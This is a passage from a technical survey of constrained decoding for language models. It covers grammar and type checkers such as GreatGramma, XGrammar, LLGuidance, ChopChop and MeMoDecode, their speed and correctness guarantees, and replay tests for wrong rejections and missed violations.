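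GreatGramma also accepts or rejects many of the sequences in advance. If a value must come next and the parser can read a sequence from an empty stack, it can read that sequence from any stack, because entries already on the stack make no difference. "Number, `+`" is in this group. Other sequences fail even when the program ignores the stack and accepts every closing bracket, so they would fail with any stack. "Number, `(`" is one, since an opening bracket can't directly follow a number. The program has to check only the remaining sequences, such as "number, `)`", against the actual stack during decoding.

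A lexer that always takes the longest match can cause the parser to reject valid code. In Java, the type `List<List<T>>` ends in two closing brackets, but such a lexer reads `>>` as a single bit-shift operator, so the parser receives the wrong symbol. Park and colleagues suggest having the lexer follow both readings and letting the parser choose. The Java grammar in their tests avoids the problem by leaving out such types.

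### The Lean proof and its assumptions

*Machine-Checked Grammar-Constrained Decoding* uses the proof language Lean to give a computer-checked proof about GreatGramma's method. The proof shows that, under certain assumptions, the checker makes no wrong rejections, misses no violations, and allows the end-of-output token exactly when the text is already grammatical.

Work on the proof uncovered a bug in the published method. The original construction allowed the end-of-output token whenever the lexer was in its start state, so that an empty output could end. But some automata return to that state in the middle of a symbol. For example, the automaton for `(ab)*a`, which matches `a`, `aba`, `ababa` and so on, is back in its start state after reading `ab`. The checker would therefore let the output end there, although `ab` doesn't match. The corrected version adds a separate start state that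 the lexer never returns to.

The proof also made explicit the assumption that there is a whitespace character that always ends the symbol before it and that the parser ignores. Looking one symbol ahead is therefore enough, because once the lexer has produced that symbol, the model can write a space and then any other symbol the grammar requires.

A checker that looks only one symbol ahead can miss a violation at the first token. For example, a grammar might require two numbers in a row. If it allows spaces between them, `1 2` is valid. If it doesn't, the lexer reads any run of digits as one number, so no text can satisfy the grammar. The checker would still allow `1`, because the grammar starts with a number.

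Whitespace-sensitive languages such as Python and YAML may break the assumption, because their indentation carries meaning. Park and colleagues ran GreatGramma on a simplified Python grammar, so the tool can work with such languages, but the theorem covers a grammar only if someone proves that the grammar meets the conditions. The Lean paper does this for a small JSON-like language, using the newline as the separator. The theorem also takes the lexer and parser as given, so it can't show that they describe the language their author intended. The verified program was written to make the proof clear rather than to run fast, and one of its searches takes exponential time.

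### How long a mask takes

XGrammar and LLGuidance are two widely used engines. XGrammar sorts tokens in advance into those it can always accept, those it can always reject and those whose validity depends on context, much as GreatGramma sorts sequences of symbols. LLGuidance arranges the vocabulary as a tree, so if no valid text can continue with `fo`, it skips every token that starts with those letters.

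LLGuidance and recent versions of XGrammar use Earley parsers. Sun, Wei and colleagues (2025) explain in *Earley-Driven Dynamic Pruning for Efficient Structured Decoding* that such a parser lists every grammar rule that could be in progress and marks how far each has got. This lets it handle ambiguous grammars, which allow several readings of the same text, but the list can grow long. Their engine, Formatron, discards entries that can no longer affect the result.

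Published timings for these engines vary greatly. Li, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification*, and Arjmandi each compared their own engine with existing ones. The table shows the time taken to compute one mask, with vocabularies of 128,000 to 152,000 tokens. A millisecond (ms) is 1,000 microseconds (µs).

| Engine | SQL, median (Arjmandi) | SQL, 99th percentile (Arjmandi) | JSON Schema, mean (Arjmandi) | JSON Schema, mean (Li and colleagues) | Java, mean (Li and colleagues) |
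|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGrammar | 589 µs | 31.8 ms | 101 µs | 26.3 ms | 310 ms |
| LLGuidance | 15 µs | 1.2 ms | 20 µs | 73 µs | 1.4 ms |
| GreatGramma | not tested | not tested | not tested | 8.6 ms | 21.4 ms |
| GRID | 7 µs | 15.9 ms | 562 µs | not tested | not tested |
| Parser Stack Classification | not tested | not tested | not tested | 2.3 µs | 2.4 µs |

The two papers' figures for XGrammar on JSON Schema differ by a factor of about 260. Li and colleagues first converted each schema into a general grammar, which may have bypassed XGrammar's optimisations for schemas. The samples and machines also differed. LLGuidance's times are more consistent, at tens of microseconds for JSON and about a millisecond for a full programming language, though it rejected the Go grammar as too complex. Anyone choosing XGrammar should time it on the grammar they plan to use.

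Parser Stack Classification is fast because, as Li and colleagues prove, a finite automaton can recognise all the parser stacks that permit a given token in a given lexer state. Their program combines these automata into one, which reads the current stack once to find a precomputed mask. The time this takes doesn't depend on vocabulary size. But the preparation took 28 seconds for an average JSON schema, nearly 8 minutes for Java and 78 minutes for SQL, with a peak of 255 GiB of memory. That preparation makes sense for a grammar that many requests share, but much less so for one used for a single short request.

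In Arjmandi's tests on JSON schemas, LLGuidance typically produced its first mask in 0.3 ms and XGrammar in 2.4 ms. For the slowest 1% of schemas, LLGuidance took at least 7.7 ms and XGrammar at least 13 seconds.

New grammars are common when a model can call external tools, because each request may offer a different set of tools with different argument formats. In *XGrammar-2*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2026) simulated requests that each offered 100 tools drawn at random from 1,908. No complete grammar recurred, but about 80% of the parts did. XGrammar-2 therefore stores masks for the parts and reuses them across requests. In tests with tool calls, it prepared a grammar in about 10 ms, while XGrammar took more than a second.

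It also postpones some of the work until decoding. On a large collection of JSON schemas, preparing all the masks in advance took 4,960 ms per schema, and each mask took 46 µs during generation. Computing masks only when needed cut preparation to 612 ms but raised the time per mask to 722 µs. Reuse across grammars and a more compact treatment of repetition reduced these times to 5.4 ms and 126 µs.

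Whether such delays matter depends on the model and on how many requests the server handles at once. In Arjmandi's tests with a 7-billion-parameter model, a token took about 7 ms, so a mask that takes 15 µs is negligible, while one that takes 30 ms delays generation. Servers usually generate the next token for a batch of requests together, so one slow mask can delay them all. An early version of GRID added 1.3% to the time per token with a single request but 5,151% with a batch of 32, partly because the masks had to wait for a single worker. After repairs, the overhead for a batch of 32 was 1.5%.

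### Which JSON Schema rules the mask enforces

JSON Schema is a standard language for describing what a JSON document must contain, such as its fields and their types. A checker can catch many more mistakes with a schema than with JSON syntax alone. Parser Stack Classification tested a 1-billion-parameter model on extracting data. The model gave exactly the right answer 55.6% of the time without a mask, 56.6% with a mask for general JSON and 68.7% with a mask for the specific schema. Larger models gain less from masking because they make fewer formal mistakes. In Arjmandi's tests on SQL, masking raised the share of correct answers from 16% to 29% for a model with half a billion parameters, but only from 52.9% to 53.7% for one with 7 billion.

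An engine that accepts JSON Schema doesn't necessarily enforce every keyword. It can build a rule into the mask, refuse the schema before generation, or ignore the rule and leave it to a later validator. Examples of all three:

| Rule | Treatment |
|---|---|
| `minLength`, `maxLength`, `minItems`, `maxItems` (limits on the length of text and lists) | XGrammar-2 enforces them |
| `allOf` (the value must satisfy several schemas at once) | GRID refuses the schema |
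| `patternProperties` (rules for all field names that fit a pattern) | GRID refuses the schema |
| `if`/`then`/`else` (rules that apply only under a condition) | GRID refuses the schema |
| some constraints on values | GRID ignores them |

A grammar can express a length limit as a counted repetition of characters. A simple approach would give the grammar a separate state for each permitted character, so a limit of 10,000 characters would need 10,000 states. XGrammar-2 represents most of a long range as one state with a counter, and uses the count to decide whether to allow tokens that the stored mask neither allows nor rules out.

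`allOf` is harder because a text must satisfy two grammars at once, and there is no general way to combine two context-free grammars into one that accepts exactly the texts that satisfy both. An engine can sometimes merge the schemas with hand-written rules. Other keywords, such as `uniqueItems`, which forbids duplicates in a list, need a different type of checker. A stack can't track duplicates in general, but a set of the items so far can, like the set of identifiers in the incident report.

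Ignoring a schema keyword is riskier than refusing the schema, because the developer notices a refusal, while output generated with a keyword ignored looks as though it has passed the full schema. Arjmandi found that LLGuidance refused 62 of 315 schemas, while XGrammar refused none but accepted some invalid documents. Unless an engine is documented to enforce every keyword in a schema, its finished output still needs to be checked with an ordinary JSON Schema validator.

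### Outputs with gaps

Text can be missing from the middle of a text as well as from the end. This happens in the partial outputs of diffusion language models, and when a code editor uses a model to fill in part of a file. Such a text is completable if its gaps can be filled so that the whole is valid.

A gap can change whether the same symbols can still become valid output. In the grammar of sums, nothing added after `1)` can make it valid. But if there is a gap between the two characters, written `1 □ )`, the model can fill it with `+(2` to make `1+(2)`. If the fixed text ends in a plus sign, as in `1 □ +`, no filling works, because a sum can't end in a plus sign.

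*Constrained Decoding of Diffusion LLMs with Context-Free Grammars* turns the problem into a comparison between the set *L* of all grammatical texts and the set *C* of all texts that contain the fixed fragments in the right places, with anything in the gaps. *C* is a regular language, because a finite automaton can recognise it by reading each fragment in turn and looping on any symbol during a gap. The partial output can be completed exactly when *L* ∩ *C* is not empty. The intersection of a context-free language and a regular one is context-free, and a program can test in polynomial time whether a context-free language is empty.

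To carry out the test, the program combines the grammar's rules with the states of the automaton. For `1 □ )`, treating the `1` as a finished number, the automaton needs three states: 0 before the `1`, 1 during the gap and 2 after the final bracket. The program looks for pieces of grammar that can take the automaton from one state to another:

1. The fixed `1` is a value that leads from state 0 to state 1.
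2. Inside the gap, a number such as `2` is a sum that leads from state 1 back to state 1.
3. An opening bracket in the gap, that sum and the fixed closing bracket make a value that leads from state 1 to state 2. A value on its own is also a sum.
4. The first value, a plus sign in the gap and this last sum make a sum that leads from state 0 to state 2.

The last piece covers the whole text, so a valid filling exists, and the same steps produce one, `+(2`. The full combined grammar grows with the cube of the number of states, because each rule with two parts has to be tried with every combination of starting, middle and final state. The paper's program avoids building all of it by working upwards from single symbols, as in the example, and stopping as soon as it finds a piece that covers the text.

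The test allows a gap to hold any amount of text, but a diffusion model often has a fixed number of empty positions. If only one token fits between `1` and `)`, the filling `+(2` may be too long. The checker would then miss a violation, as a left-to-right checker does when it ignores the token limit.

The decoder has the model propose a token and a position, tests the result and repeats the process if it fails, rather than masking the whole vocabulary. After 100 rejections, or if the model runs out of room, the decoder can itself insert a filling from the intersection. For C++ code, the checks increased the median time per token by 67% with one gap and by 205% with three. For diffusion models, the median increase in the time to complete an output was 30%.

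Much of the gain in valid syntax comes from the fillings the program inserts. When the diffusion model DreamCoder wrote C++ functions, 11% were syntactically valid without checks and 19% with checks alone. Letting the program finish the failed attempts raised this to 99.2%. Only 5.2% of the functions then passed their tests, compared with 3.7% without checks.

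## Checking names, types and references before the output is finished

A program can have correct syntax and still fail to compile because it uses a variable that doesn't exist or passes a number to a function that takes text. Such mistakes are much more common than syntax errors. In *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (2025), Mündler, He and colleagues had six open models write programs in TypeScript, a version of JavaScript that gives each value a type, such as `number` or `string`. The type checker, which also catches undeclared names, reported about 94% of the compile errors. The rest were syntax errors.

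A context-free grammar can't express these rules in general, because whether a name is valid depends on what the model declared earlier. The incident report's rules about identifiers are of the same kind. To enforce them early, a checker has to interpret the text so far and determine whether some continuation would be consistent with it.

### Why an ordinary compiler can't check a prefix

Compilers already check names and types, but they are designed for whole programs. *ChopChop* gives the example `1 + myString`. A strict type checker would reject this as a finished expression because it adds a number to a piece of text. But the model may be about to write `1 + myString.length`, which adds two numbers.

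Mündler and colleagues give a longer example. The model has written `parseInt(num`, where `num` is a number and `parseInt` needs a string as its first argument. Here are five ways to continue:

| Next text | Syntax mask | Type checker | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| `;` | rejects | rejects | the bracket is still open |
| `ber` | allows | rejects | there is no variable called `number` |
| `()` | allows | rejects | a number is not a function |
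| `, 10)` | allows | rejects | the first argument would be a number |
| `.toString()` | allows | allows | this turns the number into a string |

Without type constraints, CodeLlama 34B wrote the fourth continuation. A checker must not reject the prefix, even though it looks wrong because it has a number where a string should be, since the fifth continuation fixes it.

To accept this prefix, the checker must establish that some continuation can turn `num` into a string. This is a form of type inhabitation, the problem of deciding whether any expression built from the available names has a given type. For the simply typed lambda calculus, a small formal language that underlies many typed languages, the problem is PSPACE-complete, so it is at least as hard as 3SAT. For some richer type systems, it is undecidable.

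Everyday code avoids much of this difficulty. If the model hasn't started an expression yet, it can always write a constant of the right type, such as `"a"` for a string. The checker has to search only when the model has begun an expression that doesn't yet have the required type.

*ChopChop* notes that no algorithm can decide in general whether a prefix can be completed into a text that satisfies a given rule, even if a program can check that rule on any finished text. Practical checkers therefore restrict the language or the rule, or they misjudge some prefixes.

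### Searching for a route to the right type

A checker can build an automaton for a simple format in advance, but not one for types, because each state must also record every name declared so far, and a program can declare any number of names. Mündler and colleagues therefore create states during decoding. They construct the automaton so that every state it can enter can lead to an accepted program, which they call the prefix property. To test a prefix, the checker feeds it to the automaton one character at a time and accepts the prefix if at least one state remains.

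This property is difficult to keep inside an unfinished expression. The checker handles this in two stages. It first lists the types that the current piece could have once the model finishes it. If the program has declared a number `x` and a string `xy`, and the model has written `x`, the piece could be either a number or a string. Once the model has written `xy`, only a string is possible.

The checker then searches for a way from one of those types to the type it needs. It treats types as points on a map and operations as roads between them. For `parseInt(num`, the search goes like this:

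1. It starts at `number`, the type of `num`.
2. Numbers have a member called `toString`, so a road leads to the type "function that takes nothing and returns a string".
3. Calling that function leads to `string`, which is the goal.

The checker therefore lets the model continue with `.toString`. The model may take a different route, since the search only has to show that some route exists.

The map can be infinite. TypeScript values have a member called `valueOf`, a function that returns the value it belongs to. That function has its own `valueOf`, and so on, with a more complicated type at each step. To make sure the search ends, the checker skips a type if it is more complicated than both the start and the goal and leads to no basic type that the search hasn't already covered. The checker can therefore miss a route and wrongly reject code. Every route it does find exists, so it misses no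 violations within the part of TypeScript it covers.

The checker also tracks what unfinished code still needs, such as a return statement. DeepSeek Coder 33B wrote a function to find a number's largest divisor, with a loop that returned the first divisor it found. For a negative input, the loop would never run and the function would return nothing, although its declared return type was a number. The checker blocked the model from ending the function there, and the model added `return 1`.

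### The part of TypeScript it covers, and the results

The checker has about 11,000 lines of Python, while the TypeScript compiler has more than 427,000 lines of code. The checker covers functions, loops, arrays, tuples, sets and most operators, but not classes or types that the program defines, most imports, or functions used before their declaration. It also requires some type annotations that are optional in TypeScript.

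A call to a function that the program declares later is a forward reference, like those in the incident report. TypeScript allows such calls, so the checker is wrong whenever it rejects one. Recording the call as a pending obligation would be harder here than for the incident report, because the checker would need the function's return type before it could check the rest of the expression.

The type search is too slow to run on every token in the vocabulary. When Mündler and colleagues tried that, every task ran past their five-minute limit. Their decoder instead samples a token and then checks it. If the check fails, the decoder sets that token's probability to zero and samples again. This gives the same probabilities as masking all the bad tokens in advance, but usually needs only one check. Even with the smallest model, Gemma 2 2B, the first token sampled passed 99.4% of the time.

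The experiments used models with 2 to 34 billion parameters and two sets of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. When the models wrote programs from a description, type constraints removed 74.8% of the compile errors on HumanEval and 56.0% on MBPP. Preventing every syntax error would have removed 9.0% and 4.8%. The share of programs that passed their tests rose in relative terms by 3.5% when the models wrote from a description, 5.0% when they translated programs from Python, and 37.0% when they repaired programs that hadn't compiled. The median time per program increased by 39% on HumanEval and 52% on MBPP.

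These results come from a favourable set-up. Mündler and colleagues kept any program that compiled without constraints and used the checker only on the rest. They did this to imitate a checker that covers all of TypeScript, but it also kept wrong rejections from breaking programs that already compiled. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* applied the constraints to every task, which generally lowered the share of working programs.

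Most of the remaining compile errors came from programs that never finished. In one, CodeLlama 34B tried to use `.sort` on a number, which has no such member. The checker ruled that out, and the model wrote `.toString` instead, then added one string operation after another until it ran out of tokens. The checker allowed each of these steps because the partial program could still have been completed into one that type-checks.

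### Pruning the set of possible programs

Mündler and colleagues wrote their checker for one language and one kind of rule. *ChopChop* is a more general framework. A user supplies a grammar and one or more pruners, which are functions that take a set of programs and remove those that break a rule. After each token, ChopChop constructs the set of programs that the partial output could still become, applies the pruners and checks whether any programs remain.

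The paper's introductory example asks for a sum of odd numbers with an even total. Suppose the model has written `1+2`. The 2 may be complete or may be the start of a longer number, so three groups of programs are possible:

| Possible programs | After removing even numbers | After removing odd totals |
|---|---|---|
| `1+2` itself | none | none |
| `1+2…` with more digits in the second number | those where it ends in an odd digit | all of these, such as `1+21` |
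| longer sums that start in either way | those with only odd numbers, such as `1+21+3` | those with an even number of terms, such as `1+21+3+5` |

At least one program remains, so the prefix can be completed. If the model's next token is a plus sign, the second number is fixed at 2. Every program that starts with `1+2+` contains an even number, so the first pruner removes them all and ChopChop rejects the token.

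The third group is infinite, so ChopChop can't list its members. It stores the group as a rule that refers to itself, such as "a sum is a number, or a sum plus a number". When a pruner returns to a part of the rule it has already processed, ChopChop links back to the earlier result instead of starting again. To test whether a set is empty, ChopChop first assumes every part is empty. It then marks the parts that contain at least one finished program, then the parts it can build from those, and stops when a round marks nothing new.

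No pruner can remove all badly typed TypeScript programs and only those. The one in the paper removes only programs that are certain to be wrong, so it can miss violations but never rejects a valid program within the language it covers. In a function call, for example, infinitely many pairs of function type and argument type are possible before the model has settled on a function, so the pruner doesn't check the argument. Once the function's name is complete, the pruner looks up the argument type that function needs and starts checking. Models write the function before the argument, so few type errors get through in practice. By contrast, Mündler and colleagues' checker misses no violations but can reject valid programs.

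Both tools also reject valid programs that use features they don't support, and ChopChop supports fewer features. Only 72 of the 809 tasks in the source benchmark could be solved in the subset of TypeScript it supports.

### Equivalence to a reference program

The paper's second use of ChopChop is to rewrite a program without changing what it does. Whether two programs always give the same result is undecidable, so ChopChop requires something narrower, that a fixed list of rewrite rules can turn one program into the other.

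ChopChop applies the rules with an e-graph, a data structure that groups expressions known to be equal. The e-graph starts with the reference program. Applying a rule such as "*x* + *y* equals *y* + *x*" adds new expressions to the groups and merges groups found to be equal. ChopChop continues until the rules add nothing new or it reaches a set limit. Each expression points to groups for its parts instead of containing them in full, so a small graph can represent a very large number of programs. A finite automaton can recognise the programs in the graph, which lets ChopChop keep only those that start with the prefix.

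ChopChop prunes nothing while the model is defining a named intermediate result, because the final expression might not use it. For example, if the reference program contains `x2 - x1` twice, the model may begin with `let dx = x2 - x1`. Once this definition is complete, ChopChop adds the rule that `x2 - x1` equals `dx` and checks the rest of the program against the larger graph.

This narrower requirement can reject programs that are equivalent for reasons outside the rules. The paper's rules cover basic arithmetic and treat functions such as `sqrt` as unknown. The researchers looked for such cases by hand in 600 programs written without the equivalence check and found eight.

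In one test, the reference program was `start + (end - start) * scale`. With only a grammar mask, CodeLlama-7B ended its version without adding `start` back. An equivalence check would block the end-of-output token there, since the output could still be extended into a valid program. The grammar also let a model write an English sentence, because the words parsed as a chain of function calls. The equivalence check rules this out, since undefined names can't be equivalent to anything in the reference program.

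The paper tested three models with 7 to 13 billion parameters at five sampling temperatures. These are the numbers of successful runs, added up over models and temperatures:

| Task | Runs | No constraint | Grammar mask | ChopChop | Mündler and colleagues' checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent program | 150 | 0 | 0 | 118 | not tested |
| Equivalent program, with marks around the code | 150 | 26 | 39 | 124 | not tested |
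| TypeScript that compiles | 1,080 | 781 | 651 | 932 | 1,035 |

The first row has zeros partly because the models often added explanations to their code. The second row is a fairer comparison because the marks let the test ignore surrounding text. On TypeScript, the grammar mask did worse than no constraint because it blocked valid features outside the part of the language that ChopChop covers. Mündler and colleagues' checker did best, which *ChopChop* attributes to the checker's wider coverage. The TypeScript test counted programs that compiled, whether or not they did what the task asked.

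ChopChop is slow. Its checks added 49 to 173 milliseconds per token on CodeLlama-13B, which took about 81 milliseconds per token by itself. ChopChop spent some of that time on tokens that a fast syntax mask would have removed first.

### Designing a language that is easy to check

Someone who can choose the output language can avoid much of this work. Li, Rahili and Zhao (2025), in *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding*, designed sLua for scripts that a video game runs as soon as a model has written them. sLua is a restricted version of Lua, a language that many games use.

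In sLua, a declaration must give a variable's type before its value, as in `local range: number = 5;`. The checker therefore has the expression's required type before the model starts writing it, and has fewer possible interpretations to track. Every statement ends in a semicolon, so its end is unambiguous. The language has no recursive functions or data structures that can grow.

In return, the time needed to check a script grows linearly with its length, as long as the number of variables and the depth of nesting are bounded. The model can still write every correct sLua program. The researchers could also prove that every finished script runs to its end without an error if the game's own functions are carefully designed. They couldn't prove that the model would finish writing, and in their tests the constrained model failed only when it kept repeating itself until it reached a limit of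 1,500 tokens.

### Checking at the end of each unit

A checker can wait until the model finishes a small unit, such as a name or a statement, instead of running at every token. By then, `E1` can no longer turn into `E12`, and the expression has a definite type. If the unit fails, the decoder removes it and the model generates a replacement, so the computation used for the removed tokens is wasted.

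*IterGen* (Ugare, Gumaste and colleagues, 2024) is a tool for writing such checks, with three commands. `forward` generates text until the model has completed a chosen grammar symbol, such as a sentence or a column name. `view` returns all the text that matches a symbol, and `backward` removes a given number of symbols from the end. For a database query, a program can call `forward` to get the next column name, look it up in the database's list of columns, and call `backward` to remove it if it isn't there.

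To make this possible, the tool's parser records where each symbol starts and ends. Often the parser can't tell that a symbol has ended until the next one begins, so the decoder may have to generate one extra token and then remove it. The tool also keeps the model's cache (the stored results of its computation on earlier tokens) in step with the text, so that after a rollback the model can continue without reprocessing the whole prefix.

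A model that returns to the same point may make the same mistake again. IterGen therefore lowers the probability of tokens it has already removed. If it has removed a token *α* times, it multiplies the token's probability by (1 − *γ*)^*α*, where *γ* is a small number that the user chooses. With *γ* = 0.1, a token removed twice keeps 81% of its original probability. The model can therefore still generate a correct token that the decoder removed along with a bad one.

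IterGen improved accuracy over a grammar mask by 18.5% on average for database queries and by 17.8% for chart specifications. But its checks work on pieces of text, so to check a rule such as "no circular dependencies", the user has to write code that extracts the dependencies and assembles them into a graph.

### MeMoDecode

In *Projectional Decoding*, Chen, Hernández López and Babikian (2026) kept such a graph alongside the text and checked it at every token, without backtracking. They tested this on CLEVR, a set of questions about pictures of simple objects, where the model writes a small program to find each answer. Across three models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, 49% to 61% of programs met all the rules with a grammar mask, and the graph check raised this to 73% to 80%. The remaining failures may have come from prefixes that the check allowed but that had no valid completion, so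 the researchers suggested adding backtracking.

They did so in a system called MeMoDecode. Chen, Babikian and Hernández López (2026), in *Metamodel-Guided LLM Decoding for Consistent DSL Generation*, describe it as a tool for domain-specific languages, small languages made for one kind of task. Besides a grammar, each language has a metamodel, which lists the kinds of object a text can describe and how they may connect, and a set of further constraints. An output is consistent if it meets both. MeMoDecode works in a loop:

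1. A syntax mask blocks tokens that break the grammar.
2. When the model completes a unit, such as the description of an object or a link, a parser passes it on.
3. A mapping translates the unit into facts. For example, `1["scene"]` becomes "there is a node, its number is 1 and its type is `scene`".
4. The decoder provisionally adds these facts to a partial model, a graph that records what is known and leaves the rest open.
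5. A solver called Refinery tests whether the partial model can still grow into a complete, consistent one.
6. If it can, the decoder keeps the unit and saves a snapshot of the text, the parser's state and the partial model. If it can't, the decoder discards the unit and its facts and continues from the last snapshot.

The decoder samples at random, so the next attempt may turn out differently. If all 50 allowed retries fail, it returns to the last snapshot and finishes with only the grammar mask. The output is then usually syntactically valid but may be inconsistent.

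### Violations that later text can fix

In CLEVR, the question "What color is the cube?" has a program with four steps. `scene` returns all the objects in the picture, `filter_shape_cube` keeps the cubes, `unique` takes the only object left, and `query_color` returns its colour. The model writes these steps as nodes in a graph and links each to the next. The language has 17 constraints, including that the program must have one start and one end, the links can't form a loop, and each step must receive the right type of input.

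Step 5 of the loop has to separate violations that more text can fix from those that it can't. For example:

| State of the program | What is wrong | Can later text fix it? |
|---|---|---|
| `unique` has an input but no link to a next step | the program isn't finished | yes, by linking it to `query_color` |
| `scene` links directly to `query_color` | `query_color` needs one object and gets a set | no |
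| two steps link to `unique` | `unique` takes only one input | no |

The model can add links but can't remove them, so a missing link is fixable and a surplus or wrong link isn't.

MeMoDecode rejects a unit only if it creates a violation that nothing can fix. As the paper describes it, generation stops whenever the model draws the end-of-output token, so an output could end with a fixable violation still in it. Masking that token while such a violation remains would prevent this.

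### Opposite meanings of "sound"

Chen and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, MeMoDecode never scores lower than a grammar mask alone when both use the same model, prompt and random seed, and inconsistent outputs score zero. If the grammar mask alone produces a consistent output, every prefix of that output can be completed, so the solver rejects nothing and MeMoDecode produces the same output. If the output is inconsistent, it scores zero, and MeMoDecode can't score lower than that.

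The proof requires a "sound" solver, meaning one that makes no wrong rejections, though it may still miss violations. This is LMQL's sense of the word, and the opposite of *ChopChop*'s:

| Source | A "sound" check | Error it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | rejects only what has no valid completion | wrong rejections |
| *ChopChop* | accepts only completable prefixes | missed violations |
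| Mündler and colleagues | reports a route to a type only if one exists | missed violations |

A tool called "sound" may rule out missed violations or wrong rejections, so anyone choosing it for that reason should find out which. *ChopChop* points out that if a decoder also checks the finished output, it returns only valid outputs even when the early check misses violations. A missed violation then wastes time, but the final check can't recover a valid output that the early check wrongly rejected.

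The guarantee also depends on the solver's code being correct. In 20,250 comparisons on four languages, MeMoDecode scored higher than the grammar mask 715 times and lower once. In that case, the model had given a node a number so large that it overflowed the solver's integer format, which caused the solver to reject a valid program.

### How much MeMoDecode improves consistency

The four test languages were Taxonomy, which arranges terms in a hierarchy (100 tasks), Flowchart (326), Block, which contains commands about coloured blocks (399), and CLEVR (300). Chen and colleagues ran six open models three times on each task. The table shows the percentage of consistent outputs, first with a grammar mask and then with MeMoDecode:

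| Model | Taxonomy | Flowchart | Block | CLEVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 36.0, 66.7 | 89.1, 98.6 | 93.7, 98.8 | 5.6, 31.2 |
| Gemma4-E2B | 29.3, 44.3 | 89.0, 89.6 | 83.5, 88.6 | 20.1, 30.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 69.0, 78.3 | 96.1, 96.4 | 94.9, 95.7 | 59.8, 65.6 |
| Gemma4-26B | 70.7, 78.3 | 98.0, 98.3 | 92.2, 96.1 | 61.9, 69.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 79.3, 88.7 | 97.2, 97.2 | 92.6, 96.8 | 60.3, 67.9 |
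| Llama3.3-70B | 82.0, 91.3 | 97.2, 97.6 | 94.9, 99.4 | 58.2, 77.0 |

The average gain is 8 percentage points but varies greatly by language. Flowchart left little room for improvement because it has only five constraints and most models already met them. On CLEVR, the largest model gained almost 19 points. The grammar mask alone had made that model worse than it was without any constraints, when it was consistent 64.8% of the time. GPT-5.5, a stronger model that the researchers could run only without constraints, reached 82.9% on CLEVR and between 95% and 100% on the other three languages.

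A consistent program may still not answer the question asked. With MeMoDecode, Qwen3-0.6B wrote consistent CLEVR programs 31.2% of the time but got the right answer only 6.1% of the time. With larger models, more of the gain in consistency led to correct answers. Llama3.3-70B was correct 52.0% of the time with the grammar mask and 65.7% with MeMoDecode.

### Rolling back or starting again

The simplest alternative to rollback is best-of-*N* sampling, which generates several complete outputs and keeps one that passes a final check. MeMoDecode uses extra tokens on retries, so for a fair comparison, Chen and colleagues gave both methods the same number of tokens in a test with Qwen3-8B. They counted a task as solved by a method if at least one of that method's outputs was consistent.

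On Taxonomy, a single output took about 470 tokens with MeMoDecode, including retries, and about 350 with the grammar mask. At equal numbers of tokens, MeMoDecode solved about 93% of the tasks and repeated sampling with the grammar mask solved about 88%. MeMoDecode was slightly ahead on Flowchart and Block. On CLEVR, the language with the most constraints, the two methods were nearly equal for this model, because MeMoDecode rolled back and retried so often that repeated sampling could generate many more complete outputs with the same number of tokens.

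The comparison doesn't include the time spent reprocessing the prompt for each new output, which would favour MeMoDecode if it were counted. It also covers only one model.

The solver took little time, and most of the delay came from regenerating rejected units. Weaker models had more to regenerate because they made more mistakes. On CLEVR, MeMoDecode took about seven times as long as the grammar mask with Qwen3-0.6B, about three times as long with Qwen3-8B, and less than twice as long with Llama3.3-70B. On Taxonomy, the time per output for Llama3.3-70B rose only from about 11.2 to 11.8 seconds.

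## Testing an early check for wrong rejections and missed violations

A proof about a checker's algorithm doesn't cover mistakes in its code, such as MeMoDecode's integer overflow, and most checkers have no proof. Anyone who relies on a checker therefore has to test it. Missed violations are fairly easy to notice, because an ordinary validator will find them in the finished output. Wrong rejections are harder to notice, because the model writes something else instead, the result passes validation, and nobody learns that the checker blocked a better answer.

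### The replay test

A tester can look for both errors by feeding finished outputs through the checker one token at a time, as if a model were writing them:

1. Take outputs that a validator accepts and replay each one, finishing with the end-of-output token. Any rejection is wrong, because the rest of the output is itself a valid continuation.
2. Replay invalid outputs, and count the tokens between the point at which the violation becomes certain and the point at which the checker rejects. A rejection before the certain point is also wrong.
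3. Run an independent validator on every complete output, and compare its verdict with the checker's final one.

To know where a violation becomes certain, a tester can make one change to a valid output. In the sample incident report, E1 needs E2. If we change E2's empty `needs` list to `["E1"]`, the dependencies become certain to be circular at the closing quotation mark of the new reference. A checker that looks for circular dependencies only when the list of entries closes would catch this one entry late. If we instead delete the E2 entry, E1's reference to it becomes a violation only when the list of entries closes, so a checker that rejects the output earlier fails the test.

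The validator in the third part shouldn't share a grammar or parser with the checker, or both could make the same mistake. The valid outputs should include some that the model wrote with the checker off, because outputs written with it on have already passed it, and handwritten examples may lack features that the model often uses. The sample also has to be large enough to reveal rare wrong rejections. If a checker accepts all of 1,000 valid outputs, we can be about 95% confident that it rejects fewer than 0.3% of outputs like them.

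Li and colleagues, who built Parser Stack Classification, ran a replay test on five engines. They used 1,000 programs each in Java, Go and SQL, and 1,337 valid and 2,072 invalid JSON documents. Most engines handled over 99% of the samples correctly. Formatron handled only 67% of the SQL programs correctly, because it rejected column aliases (new names a query gives to columns). LLGuidance handled every Java program correctly with the vocabularies of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 but only 94% with Gemma 3's, so the test is worth repeating for each tokenizer. Parser Stack Classification's own few errors came from its lexer, taken from GreatGramma, which assumes that every character fits inside one token, while some tokenizers split a character across several.

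These scores are probably a little too high. Li and colleagues kept only the programs that the Lark parser could read and the schemas for which Lark judged every sample correctly. Parser Stack Classification is itself built on Lark, so it wasn't tested on samples that Lark couldn't handle. The researchers also recorded whether an engine rejected each invalid document, but not how late the rejection came.

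Unusual inputs need tests of their own. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) describes 16 small tests of an engine that limits names to a declared list. One test uses a name containing characters that have special meaning in the grammar notation, to check that the engine treats them as plain text.

### JSON Schema engines that allow too much or too little

Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *JSONSchemaBench*, collected 9,558 JSON schemas from real software and used most of them to test six engines. They distinguish three kinds of coverage:

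- declared coverage is the share of schemas that the engine accepts without an error;
- empirical coverage is the share for which the model's output turned out valid;
- true coverage is the share for which the engine allows exactly the valid documents.

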